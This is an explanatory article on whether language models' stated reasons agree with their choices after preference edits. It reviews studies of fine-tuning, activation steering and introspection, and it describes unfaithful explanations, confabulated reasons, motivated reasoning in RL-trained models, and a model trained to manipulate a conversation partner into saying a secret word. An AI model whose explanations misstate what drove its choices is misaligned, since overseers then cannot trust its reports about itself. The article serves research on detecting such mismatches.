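# Agreement between language models' edited choices and the reasons they give for them

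## Editing a model's choices and asking it for reasons

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will usually pick one of two options when a user asks it to, and will nearly always give a reason if the user then asks why. Developers and researchers can make a model switch its choice in several ways, such as training it on the answers they want or altering its internal activity while it runs. Any deliberate change of this sort is a preference edit. The pre-edit model is the model before the change, and the edited model is the model after it.

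A model's reasons are a separate output from its choices, and they may not change when an edit changes the choices. The edited model may cite new considerations that support its new choices, keep citing the old ones, or make up reasons to suit whatever it has just picked. This matters to anyone who reads a model's reasons to find out what an edit did. For example, a developer who has trained a model to be more patient with money may want to know whether it now gives more weight to the future or has only learned which answer letter to print. Few studies have edited a model's preferences and then examined its reasons, so much of the relevant evidence comes from unedited models.

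### Forced choices and utility scales

Much of the research on model preferences relies on forced choices, in which the prompt describes two outcomes and tells the model to answer with the letter of the one it would prefer. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 outcomes, among them receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike, and put pairs of them to 23 models. They asked most questions ten times and in both orders, because some models lean toward one letter. Offered $3,000 or a car, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "A" whichever came first. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when it was $1,000, it chose the car. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the model expresses indifference by always answering "A" when the format forbids a tie. Averaging over the two orders turns such answers into an even split.

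Researchers fit a utility scale to thousands of the model's choices between pairs of outcomes. Each outcome gets an average score and a spread, which represents how much the model's choices about it vary. The predicted chance that the model picks one outcome over another depends on the gap between their averages, relative to their combined spread. If the averages are equal, the predicted chance is 50%. If the gap is as large as the combined spread, the model is predicted to pick the higher outcome about 84% of the time. The researchers find the scores that best reproduce the recorded choices, then test them on pairs left out of the fitting. If no set of scores does well, the model has no consistent ranking of those outcomes. The larger models in the study had more consistent rankings than the smaller ones.

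The method also works for choices about money and time. Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and a sum between $500 and $30,000 paid one to sixty months later. For each delay, they worked out what later sum the model treated as equal to $1,000 today. Buchanan and Foster (2026) show in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that the rule a model uses to draw its next word has the same mathematical form as the economists' model of noisy choice. This lets them read preferences more directly, from the model's internal scores for the possible answers.

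Studies of unedited models show that such scales have limits. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted scales for seven models that predicted held-out choices with 94% accuracy on average. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition. Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome 51% of the time, no better than chance, although text written when models were simply urged to do well won 77% of its comparisons. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked the same questions inside a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay and a video script, and the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of about 2.5. A scale fitted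 to forced choices therefore describes forced choices in a given setting, and may not describe anything wider.

Even perfectly consistent choices can also leave it unclear which difference between the options drove the decision, because options usually differ in several ways at once. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) make this point about human choices in *From Weights to Words*. One obvious way to find out which difference mattered is to ask whoever made the choice.

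### The citizens' assembly edit

*Utility Engineering* also contains a well-documented preference edit. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly, a group of ordinary people drawn by lot who deliberate on a public question. They took profiles from US census data (age, occupation, income, state and so on), added a party affiliation at random, and had a large model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, answer each question in the role of six such citizens. The simulated citizens voted without deliberating, and their vote shares became the target for the edit.

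They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to reproduce those shares. If four of the six citizens chose the first outcome, the training pushed the model toward a 67% chance of printing "A" and a 33% chance of printing "B". The preference data contained nothing else for the model to learn to write, so this is bare-choice training, which means fine-tuning on answers such as "A" or "B" without reasons. To protect the model's general abilities, a second term in the training objective penalized the model whenever its internal activity on ordinary instruction-following text moved away from the original model's at any layer.

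The training used 10,196 questions and the test another 2,550. The model sided with the assembly's majority on 73.2% of the test questions before the edit and 90.6% afterwards. This is a real gain on held-out choices, but the test questions were similar to the training questions. All the questions drew on the same 373 outcomes, so the average outcome appeared in about 68 of them, and a typical test question would have paired two outcomes that the model had already met in other pairings. Mazeika and colleagues also report visibly less political bias in the edited model's preferences over US policies and read this as significant generalization, but those preferences also come from forced choices.

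One of their measures, which they call utility maximization, used free writing. They asked the model open questions, such as which painting it would save from a museum fire, and counted how often it named the option that ranks highest on its own fitted scale. It did so 36.6% of the time before the edit and 30.0% after. They describe utility maximization as mostly preserved, though this is a drop of nearly a fifth. They counted only which option the model named, not any reasons it gave.

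The paper describes no test in which the edited model explains a choice, reasons before choosing or discusses its priorities in general, so it does not compare the model's reasons before and after the edit. Such a test would be useful because the training objective gives some grounds to expect a mismatch between choices and reasons. Training changed the model's answers to two-option questions while keeping its processing of ordinary text close to the original, and explanations are much more like ordinary text than like single-letter answers. The model may therefore still give its old reasons, but this has not been tested.

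### Edits that reach the text of reasons

Other methods train on more than a letter. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning uses whole responses, and preference optimization usually does too. Preference optimization starts from pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better and one as worse. Direct preference optimization, a widely used version, raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model. If the better response is "You should wait, because the extra money is worth it", the update reinforces the reason after "because" along with the advice. If the pair were just "B" and "A", the same algorithm would not train on any reasons, so whether an edit directly trains reasons depends on the content of the responses rather than on the algorithm.

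*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models through supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, using GPT-4o to judge whether their free-text answers supported, opposed or stayed neutral on topics such as immigration. Most of the change in stance came during supervised fine-tuning, often within the first tenth of the run. Preference optimization on standard datasets then changed little, because the preferred and rejected responses in those datasets expressed nearly the same values. When the researchers deliberately built pairs that differed in values, preference optimization did shift the models' stances. The study did not compare these written stances with forced choices.

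Reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training favors the ones that score well, affects a model's reasons less directly. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on questions that offer a choice between an immediate reward and a larger delayed one. The model wrote some reasoning, then an answer. For each question, they generated 16 completions and scored them by which option the answer recommended, with a small penalty for bad formatting. They labeled the best completion "chosen" and the worst "rejected", trained on those labels, and repeated the process for ten rounds. The score did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, but the labels covered the entire completion, so training made whatever reasoning came before a chosen answer more likely, whether it was good or bad.

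Researchers can steer a model without changing its weights. They record its internal activity on two contrasting sets of texts, take the difference between the averages, and add that difference to its activity while it runs. Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this to Qwen3-32B with short-term and long-term answers, then asked it to advise a user who could take one sum now or another after a delay. The unsteered model recommended the later payment in 55% of cases. The strongest steering toward the short term lowered that to 36%, and the strongest steering toward the long term raised it to 80%. On average, the later sum had to be 8.3 times the immediate one before the short-term version recommended waiting, compared with 2.7 times for the unsteered model and 1.1 times for the long-term version.

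They added the vector at every word the model generated, so it would also have affected any explanation the model gave. But they switched off the model's reasoning mode, asked for an answer in a few words, and collected no reasons. A smaller experiment hints at what they might have found. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) steered the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B-Instruct in a similar way. This changed its forced choices and also shifted its open-ended writing from the language of triage toward the language of strategy. However, the shift was in how the model framed general text, and the model was not giving reasons for a particular choice.

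### The payment example

An invented case makes the possibilities easier to tell apart. A model that can have $1,000 today or $1,400 in a year takes the $1,000. Asked why, it talks about the value of having cash at hand. Researchers then put it through bare-choice training on a few thousand questions of this type, with varying sums and delays, where the correct letter is always that of the larger, later payment. Now they offer it $600 today or $850 in ten months, a pair that was not in the training data. It picks the $850. Someone asks for the reason, and the model might give any of these:

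- "An extra $250 is worth a ten-month wait." This is a new-value reason. It favors the option chosen and expresses the patience that the training rewarded.
- "What matters most is having cash at hand, and $850 leaves more of it at hand." This is an old-value reason bent to fit. The model still appeals to ready cash, which used to speak for the early payment, and stretches it to cover the late one.
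- "Money today is safer than a promise about next year." This is a reason for the other option. Read at face value, it recommends the $600 that the model has just turned down.
- "It is the better choice overall." This is an empty reason, and it would fit either option equally well.

The appeal to cash at hand and the remark about promises are both lagging reasons, because they reflect the model's values from before the edit even though its choice has changed. A reader who looks only for contradictions will catch the remark about promises but miss the appeal to cash.

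Even the first answer may not reflect the rule the model learned. The training questions would have rewarded a model for preferring the larger sum, preferring the later date or ignoring dates, since all three rules pick the same letters. If the choice were between $900 today and $850 in ten months, a model that had learned to prefer the later date would take the $850. Yet whenever the later option offered more money, that model might still say the extra money was worth the wait. Favoring the chosen option is therefore only one sense in which a reason can agree with a choice.

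### Where the reason appears

A stated reason is any text in which the model gives a point in favor of an option. Experimenters can collect one before the choice, after it, or in a separate conversation, but the results are not interchangeable.

The simplest time to ask for reasons is after the choice. The model has answered "B", the user asks why, and the model writes an explanation with its own answer in view. That answer is a strong cue, and a model can make a decent case for the $850 option just from seeing the letter, with no access to whatever produced it. With steering, the experimenter also has to decide whether to keep the added vector on during the explanation. If the experimenter turns it off after the answer, the unedited model has to defend a choice it would not have made.

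When the reason comes before the choice, it can influence the choice. It is then part of a reasoning trace, also known as chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer. Trhlik and colleagues gave their models up to 768 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning before the final letter, and found that the main patterns held when they repeated the experiments with one-token answers. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) reports that asking unedited models for an explanation systematically shifts their risky choices. In tests of patience by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, also on unedited models, step-by-step reasoning strengthened a 4-billion-parameter model's bias toward the present and made an 8-billion-parameter one oddly patient. A model edited by bare-choice training may be especially likely to behave differently when it reasons first, since its training never included any reasoning before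 the letter. The payment model might write about ready cash and then choose the $600. Its reason and its choice would agree, but the edit's effect would not appear. An experimenter who recorded only the reasoned answers could mistake that for a failed edit, so the same items also need a run with bare answers.

In a separate conversation, the model has no earlier choice to defend. The user might ask how one should weigh a payment today against a larger one next year. The answers can differ sharply from the model's choices, even if nobody has edited the model. Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o's forced choices implied a trade of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they remark that the same model may deny any such preference when asked outright. Researchers can also use a separate conversation to ask a model to forecast its own behavior. *Looking Inward* (2024) found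 that models trained to make such forecasts adjusted them after their behavior changed, but forecasts differ from reasons, and models without that training may not do the same.

A new chat also changes the context, and Trhlik and colleagues found that context alone shifts preferences. If the payment model chooses the later sum in one chat but its answer in another favors immediate cash, the edit may have changed its choices without changing the reasons it gives, or the two contexts may produce different answers. Running the unedited model through the same two chats would show how much of the mismatch existed before the edit.

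## What it means for a reason to agree with a choice

A reason can agree with a choice in three senses. It can favor the chosen option, help people predict the model's next choice, or identify something that influenced the current choice. Any one of these can hold without the other two. For example, when the payment model chooses $850 in ten months and gives the reason that an extra $250 is worth the wait, the reason clearly favors that option. But it may not help anyone predict the model's next choice, and the extra money may not have influenced this one.

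### Support, prediction and cause

A reason has support agreement with a choice if, read at face value, it favors the option the model chose. Checking this takes only the two options and the text of the reason. Ideally, the reader judges which option the reason favors without knowing which one the model chose, since a reader who knows may find support for that choice in almost any reason.

A reason that agrees with a choice plays roughly the role of what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) calls a normative reason, a consideration that counts in favor of an action. Such a consideration can favor an action without settling whether to do it. For example, the fact that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, even if it would embarrass someone. A model's reason can likewise mention points on both sides, as in "The $600 is safer, but the extra $250 matters more",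 and the reader then has to score it by the side it favors overall.

A reason has predictive agreement if it helps an outsider predict the model's other choices. Outsiders can often guess those choices anyway, so the test compares their predictions with and without the reason. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison on 18 unedited models in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. Explanations improved predictions on average, but some supported one choice and misled observers about the next. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, citing the principle that it should not actively intervene when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, the model should still have gone straight on under the same principle, but it chose to swerve into the men.

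A reason has causal agreement if the consideration it cites influenced the choice. This cannot be established from the text alone. An experimenter has to change the consideration, for instance by reducing the later payment while keeping everything else fixed, and see whether the choice changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between a reason that supports an action and one that causes it with a corrupt finance minister who introduces a sugar tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason to introduce it, but she did not act for that reason.

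Causal agreement requires only that the cited consideration played a part in the choice, so a reason can meet this standard and still leave out much of what influenced the choice. *State over Tokens* (2025), a paper on the role of reasoning text in language models, cites evidence that such text can omit factors critical to the final answer.

If the payment model has learned only to prefer the later date, its remark about the extra $250 agrees with its choice in just one of the three senses, support agreement. The sums played no part in the choice, and the remark would mislead an outsider about what the model chooses when the early payment is larger.

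Suppose the same model takes the $850 and says, "The trouble with the $850 is that it is ten months away." This reason has only causal agreement. The delay did affect the choice, because the edit made the model prefer later payments. But taken at face value, the sentence is a reason against the $850, and an outsider who read it would expect the model to choose early payments from then on.

An example of predictive agreement alone needs a different hidden rule. Suppose the edited model takes the later payment when the prompt gives the delay in months and the early payment when the prompt gives it in years, and the test items use years for every delay longer than twelve months. The model takes the later payment of $850 and says, "Waiting is a cost, and I refuse to pay it for more than a year." This reason counts against the $850, if it bears on this choice at all, and the length of the wait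 did not cause the choice. But an outsider could use the one-year cutoff to predict every choice in the set.

### New values or old ones

Researchers know what the model chose before the edit and what the edit rewarded, so they can also check whether a reason expresses the old values or the new ones. They need to write down both sets of values before reading any reasons. For the payment model, the old values might be getting money immediately and the safety of already having it, and the new value might be getting a larger sum later.

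Suppose they test the edited model on 100 held-out pairs and its choice has changed on 90 of them. They ask for a reason each time and sort the 90 reasons as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Reason given for a changed choice | Number | Share of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Cites the new value and favors the chosen option | 60 | 67% |
| Cites the old value but still favors the chosen option | 20 | 22% |
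| Favors the option the model turned down | 10 | 11% |

Support agreement is 89%, because 80 of the 90 reasons favor the chosen option, but a quarter of those 80 still appeal to ready cash. Anyone who saw only the 89% would probably miss this and conclude that the model's reasons had changed along with its choices. A second model could also reach 89% by giving 80 old-value reasons, all stretched to fit the later payment, and never mentioning the new value. The contradiction rate would not distinguish the two models, since it would be 11% for both. The share of new-value reasons would, since it is 67% for the first model and zero for the second.

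The ten contradictory reasons may also express the old values, as "Money today is safer than a promise about next year" does. If they all do, 30 of the 90 reasons are lagging.

The ten unchanged choices should be counted separately. If the model still takes the early payment on those items and gives ready cash as its reason, its reasons fit both its choices and its old values, so the reasons do not lag behind the choices. Including these items would raise support agreement to 90% and lower the share of new-value reasons to 60%, even though the results for the 90 changed items would be the same.

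Sorting reasons this way can raise doubts about whether they match what caused the choices, but it cannot show what the cause was. The 90 items are very similar. If a single rule produced all the changed choices, and it responds to only one of the two considerations, then the 60 reasons about a larger sum and the 20 about ready cash cannot all have causal agreement. This kind of argument assumes that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes this assumption and notes that it is better suited to disproving an explanation than to proving one. The assumption also may not hold for an edited model, which could have learned one rule for short delays and another for long ones.

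### Plausibility, faithfulness and motivated reasoning

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. It differs from support agreement because a reason can favor the chosen option without being convincing ("Take the $850, because ten is a lucky number of months"). A sensible reason can also favor the option that wasn't chosen, as the remark about promises does.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They argue that people can judge only plausibility by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation.

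An explanation can also be useful without showing how a system reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights parts of its input to show what its answer depended on. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the system reached its answers.

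Causal agreement is the sense closest to faithfulness, but it is narrower because it concerns only the consideration the model cites. Researchers use "faithfulness" for several measurements. Mayne and colleagues measure predictive agreement and call it faithfulness, while Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, treat help with prediction as a sign that an explanation is useful. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, compare the weights a model reports for features such as price and noise with the weights they infer from its choices. They call the correlation between the two sets of weights "faithfulness", though "report-choice correlation" is a more specific name.

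These measures rest on different assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, warns that conclusions about faithfulness can vary across tasks and models as a result. A claim that an edited model's explanations are "faithful" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

For *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two experts read more than 1,000 reasoning traces from four unedited models and judged whether each one reflected the model's real reasoning. They judged the traces unfaithful for 185 of 790 correct answers and faithful for 189 of 393 wrong ones. By these labels, a correct answer does not guarantee a faithful trace, and there is little reason to expect faithful traces from an edited model just because it reliably picks the target option. But the experts could not observe the models' internal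 reasoning, so they looked for visible signs such as skipped steps and one-sided explanations. If Jacovi and Goldberg are right about human judges, the labels at least partly measure plausibility.

Motivated reasoning is reasoning biased toward a conclusion the reasoner already favors, and it can be fully faithful. Howe and Carroll, who observed it in models they had trained by reinforcement learning, describe faithfulness as a matter of whether a model "says what it thinks" and motivated reasoning as a matter of whether it "thinks what it wants to think".

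Suppose the payment model writes a trace that plays down every risk of waiting so that the $850 looks best, and this one-sided argument produces its answer. The trace is faithful because the argument in it led to the answer, but the reasoning is motivated. If the trace instead weighs both payments fairly but the answer comes from a learned habit of printing "B", the trace is unfaithful even though the reasoning in it is genuine.

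Motivated reasoning should raise support agreement, because it consists largely of finding arguments for the favored option. Rationalization should raise it too, because it means composing reasons to fit a choice that was settled without them. A high score could therefore be a sign of either. Unlike rationalization, motivated reasoning may be how the model arrives at its choice.

### Hard cases

Some reasons fit both options. "It is the better choice overall" is an obvious example. "I want to be financially secure" is harder to spot, because security could mean cash in hand or a larger total. A reader who knows that the model took the $850 will probably count this reason as support, but it should not count, because the reason alone does not show which payment it favors. If 15 of the 80 supporting reasons in the example were like this, support agreement would fall from 89% to 72%.

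A model can also name the true cause of its choice by guessing. The classic evidence that people do this comes from Nisbett and Wilson (1977). *Telling More Than We Can Know* describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows in which participants read a file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counselor. The experimenters varied five details, such as whether she had an excellent academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Participants rated her, then estimated how much each detail had influenced their ratings. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would influence someone.

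The participants' reports correlated at .94 with the true effects on ratings of her intelligence, but this is not clear evidence of self-knowledge, because the outsiders' guesses correlated at .98. For ratings of how likable, sympathetic and flexible she was, the participants' correlations were only −.31, .14 and .11, and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were applying the same common-sense theories, which happened to be right about intelligence.

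A lucky report of this kind still has causal agreement, because the definition concerns what influenced the choice, not how the model came to cite it. Atkinson and colleagues ask separately whether a self-report is accurate and whether it arises from the process it describes. They suggest that a model whose self-reports are accurate but don't arise from that process might be a "correct confabulator".

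Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain how an edit could lead a model to report a preference accurately without the preference causing the report. Fine-tuning that makes a model seek risks may also separately teach it that it seeks risks. The model would then go on reporting the preference even if the preference somehow disappeared. Similarly, a developer who made the payment model patient and later reversed the edit could find that it still describes itself as patient.

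One way to check whether a model's explanation is guesswork is to have another model explain the same choice. Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones written by models from other families that had given the same answer. The replacements gave observers 88% to 95% as much help with prediction, depending on the family. The models had some advantage in explaining themselves, but other capable models could provide most of the benefit by guessing.

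Other reasons correctly explain a type of choice in general but don't explain the particular choice. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties and checked that none of his enemies had come. Liking the people there is a good explanation of why people generally enjoy parties, but he may have enjoyed this one for another reason.

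Suppose, similarly, that the edited payment model usually responds to the extra money but defaults to "B" when the two sums are nearly equal, much as GPT-4o defaulted to "A" in the study by Mazeika and colleagues. Offered $840 today as option A or $850 in ten months as option B, it takes the $850 and says that the extra money is worth the wait. This reason favors the chosen option and would help an outsider predict the model's choices on most other pairs, but it is false here because the model chose by the letter. Swapping the letters would reveal the error, which an average over many items would hide, because predictive agreement depends on a whole set of choices and causal agreement has to hold for each one.

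### The pre-edit baseline

The pre-edit model's reasons may already have disagreed with its choices. Suppose that before the edit the payment model chose the $600 and gave the reason "An extra $250 is worth a ten-month wait." After the edit it chooses the $850 and gives the same reason. Its reason now agrees with its choice and expresses the new value, although only the choice has changed. If 25 of the 60 new-value reasons in the example were like this, the edit would have introduced new-value reasons on only 35 of the 90 items, or 39% rather than 67%. Such cases may well occur, since Mazeika and colleagues remark that GPT-4o may deny, when asked directly, a preference that its forced choices imply.

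The same problem affects contradictions. The 11 percent rate alone doesn't show that the edit did damage. If the pre-edit model also gave reasons for the rejected option on ten of those 90 items, the overall rate is unchanged. The experimenter would still have to check whether they were the same ten items, since the edit could have removed some contradictions and created others.

Every test of agreement needs a baseline from before the edit. To get one, researchers give the unedited model the same items, in the same wording and order, and record both its choices and its reasons. Running the unedited model twice shows how much its reasons vary by chance. Whoever sorts the reasons should not know whether the edited or unedited model wrote them.

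Experiments by Atkinson and colleagues show how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a report-choice correlation. They used bare-choice training to teach models of several sizes to choose on behalf of fictitious characters with randomly assigned tastes, then asked about those tastes in separate conversations. Before training, every model except the smallest, which had 0.6 billion parameters, had a report-choice correlation better than chance. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that common sense was guiding both the choices and the reports. After training, the correlations were negative for the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models, and only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, began to recover its original level. Without the baseline, the largest model's final correlation could be mistaken for an effect of training.

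The baseline for an edited model's preferences should come from questioning a saved copy of the pre-edit model, not from asking the edited model what it used to prefer. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which people wrote essays against their own opinions and then shifted toward what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinions as their old ones, while people in a control group remembered correctly. An edited model may be no better at describing its former preferences.

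## Whether explanations change when only choices are trained

Training a model only on its choices can also change how it explains them. In two linked experiments, models learned new preferences from training on only the letters "A" and "B", and some could then describe those preferences fairly well in a separate conversation. But the descriptions were less reliable than the choices. In one model they became accurate long after the choices did, and in several smaller models they never became accurate.

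### Earlier experiments

*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) reports an early test that failed completely. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, to label strings of five words as true or false under simple rules, such as "contains the word 'lizard'". Each prompt gave 32 labeled strings, from which the model had to work out the rule, and then a new string to label. The researchers also altered some strings, for instance by misspelling the key word, to check that the model had learned the intended rule and not a rough substitute.

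On ten types of rule, the fine-tuned model correctly labeled more than 90% of both the ordinary and the altered strings. When prompted to state the rule in words, it never did so correctly. When it had to choose between a correct and an incorrect statement of the rule, it did better than chance on only about half of the types.

This result may hold mainly for older models. GPT-3 was a base model, not trained to follow instructions. Unedited GPT-4, which also worked from labeled examples in the prompt, stated the rule correctly 72% of the time on its three best rule types, compared with 7% for unedited GPT-3 on its own best three.

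Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) had more success in *Tell me about yourself*, where they fine-tuned models on examples of a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. The training data never described the tendency, but the models could name it afterwards. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, quotes one exchange in which a researcher asked a model about its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, and the model answered "Risk-seeking".

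Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reran three of these settings on other models. They trained Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to take gambles, such as choosing an even chance of a large reward over a smaller guaranteed one. Then they asked it whether it preferred risk or safety, which way it thought its fine-tuning had pushed it, and how risk-seeking it was on a scale from 0 to 100. Every answer on the test set fitted the training, as did 85% of answers from a model trained to write insecure code. For models trained to lure a conversation partner into saying a secret word, the figure was 56% or 66%, depending on the word.

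Questions like these are a coarse test of an explanation. A model that guessed between "risk" and "safety" would be right half the time, and a general statement about liking risk does not show how the model weighs one lottery against another.

### One hundred characters with random tastes

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, designed a finer test that a model could not pass by guessing. They invented 100 shoppers, each a well-known character choosing between two items of one kind. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. A character's two options always differed on the same five attributes, such as a condo's floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five attribute weights at random between −100 and 100. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight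 means less.

The character then chooses by adding up the weighted attributes of each option and taking the option with the higher total:

choose A if w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅ > w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + w₃b₃ + w₄b₄ + w₅b₅, and otherwise choose B

Here w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights, and a₁ to a₅ and b₁ to b₅ are the attributes of options A and B, each rescaled by the attribute's range. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of 100 and floor area a weight of 60, and two condos differ only in these two attributes. Condo A's ceilings are higher by 0.4 of the range, which is worth 40 points. Condo B's floor area is larger by 0.8 of the range, which is worth 48 points, so Macbeth chooses condo B.

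Plunkett and colleagues worked out 50 such choices for each character and fine-tuned GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on all 5,000. The prompt named the character, listed the attributes of both options and told the model to answer only "A" or "B". The weights never appeared in the training data. The models couldn't guess them from common sense either, because the weights were random and Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

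To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them 50 new choices per character, each in its own conversation. They then used logistic regression to find the five weights that best accounted for each set of choices. These are the learned weights, which can differ from the targets if training only partly succeeded.

The explanations came from another set of separate conversations. In each prompt, the researchers showed the model a new pair of options and asked it to report how heavily it weighted each of the five attributes, from −100 to 100, without giving its decision. They averaged ten such reports per character. The model never saw its own choices while reporting, so it could not infer its preferences from them.

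The learned weights correlated with the targets at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training worked. The reported weights correlated with the learned weights at .54 and .50. The weights the models reported before the edit, in answer to the same questions, correlated with the learned weights at only .10 and −.01. The edit therefore changed the models' explanations as well as their choices, although the training data contained no explanations.

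A report-choice correlation of about .5 still leaves room for serious errors. The table shows an invented case in which the correlation is .53.

| Condo attribute | Weight in the model's choices | Weight the model reports |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling height | 100 | 60 |
| Floor area | 60 | −30 |
| Walkability | −20 | 40 |
| Natural light | −50 | 10 |
| Quiet surroundings | −80 | −70 |

The model's reported weights are roughly right for the two attributes that matter most but have the wrong sign for the other three. Between the two condos above, this model would choose condo B for its floor area. But its reported weight for floor area is negative, so the reported weights favor condo A. The report would not support this choice, even though the model's reports are, on the whole, informative about its choices.

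Plunkett and colleagues also had the edited models choose on behalf of 100 characters that had not appeared in training, where the models relied on the preferences they already assumed. Their reports correlated with those choices at .46 and .40, so the models described their newly trained preferences about as well as those that training had not changed. By comparison, the highest correlation to date in studies that ask people to report their own attribute weights is about .80.

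The experiment is less informative about ordinary explanations. A list of weights is a very compact explanation, and a model that produces a good one may still give poor reasons in prose. The prompt for the reports was also almost identical to the training prompt, with the same character and attributes and a pair of options to consider. Plunkett and colleagues chose this wording to put the model in the mindset of making a decision. A more open question, such as what Macbeth looks for in a home, might have produced the old common-sense answer. The models also chose on behalf of characters, so the results may not carry over to preferences that a model states as its own.

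### Accurate choices before accurate reports

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3, a family of models with openly available weights, so they could examine the models' internals as well as question them. They froze the original weights and trained adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to each layer. They also recorded the probability the model gave to each letter, not only the letter it picked, because a choice made with 98% confidence is stronger evidence of a preference than one made with 52%.

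Models of every size, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, learned to make the right choices, with correlations of around 0.9 between learned and target weights. The poor reports mentioned earlier therefore could not have been predicted from how well the models chose. The correlation between reports and choices was negative in the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and recovered only partially in the largest.

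The negative correlations are odd because pre-edit preferences cannot easily explain them. If an edited model kept reporting those preferences, its reports should be roughly unrelated to a set of random new weights, as the pre-edit reports were in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment. A clearly negative correlation means that the reports do depend on the new preference but tend to get its direction wrong, so someone who relied on them would do worse than someone who ignored them. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the explanation involves where in the network the preference is located, but say that the result remains unexplained.

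They then looked for training settings that would produce better reports from the 32-billion-parameter model. They tried 15 random combinations and picked the one with the best average of two scores, the accuracy of the choices and the report-choice correlation. With these settings, the model's choices correlated with the targets at 0.82 by checkpoint 1000 (a copy of the model saved partway through training), but the report-choice correlation was only about 0.25. By checkpoint 3000, the first correlation had risen to 0.92 and the second to 0.83, even though the training hadn't rewarded accurate reports.

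If the checkpoints are numbered by training step, as is usual, the model had been trained on about 32,000 choices by the earlier checkpoint and 96,000 by the later one. A developer who stopped training once the choices looked good could easily have ended up with a model that chose well but explained its choices badly. The delay might also lead a developer to give up too early on a model's explanations. But the researchers selected these settings partly for good reports, so the 0.83 is evidence of what bare-choice training can achieve in a large model, not of what it usually achieves.

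A correlation of 0.25 also does not show what the model was reporting at checkpoint 1000. It may have been reporting its old common-sense preferences, a garbled version of the new ones, or a mixture. Determining how many of the errors were lagging reasons would require comparing its reports with the pre-edit model's, attribute by attribute.

All these results come from Qwen3's non-reasoning mode, in which the model answers immediately. Atkinson and colleagues also tested 19 checkpoints of the same 32-billion-parameter model with reasoning switched on, although they had trained it with reasoning off. With reasoning on, the report-choice correlation did not collapse early and stayed comparatively high throughout. By the end of training, it was close to its level without reasoning.

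Reasoning may have helped the model retrieve and report its new preferences. But early in training it could also have shifted both the choices and the reports back toward common sense, so that they agreed without reflecting the new preferences. That shift cannot explain the agreement at the end of training, when the reports also correlated highly with the target weights. The test covered a single training run, so it is unclear how reliably reasoning removes the delay.

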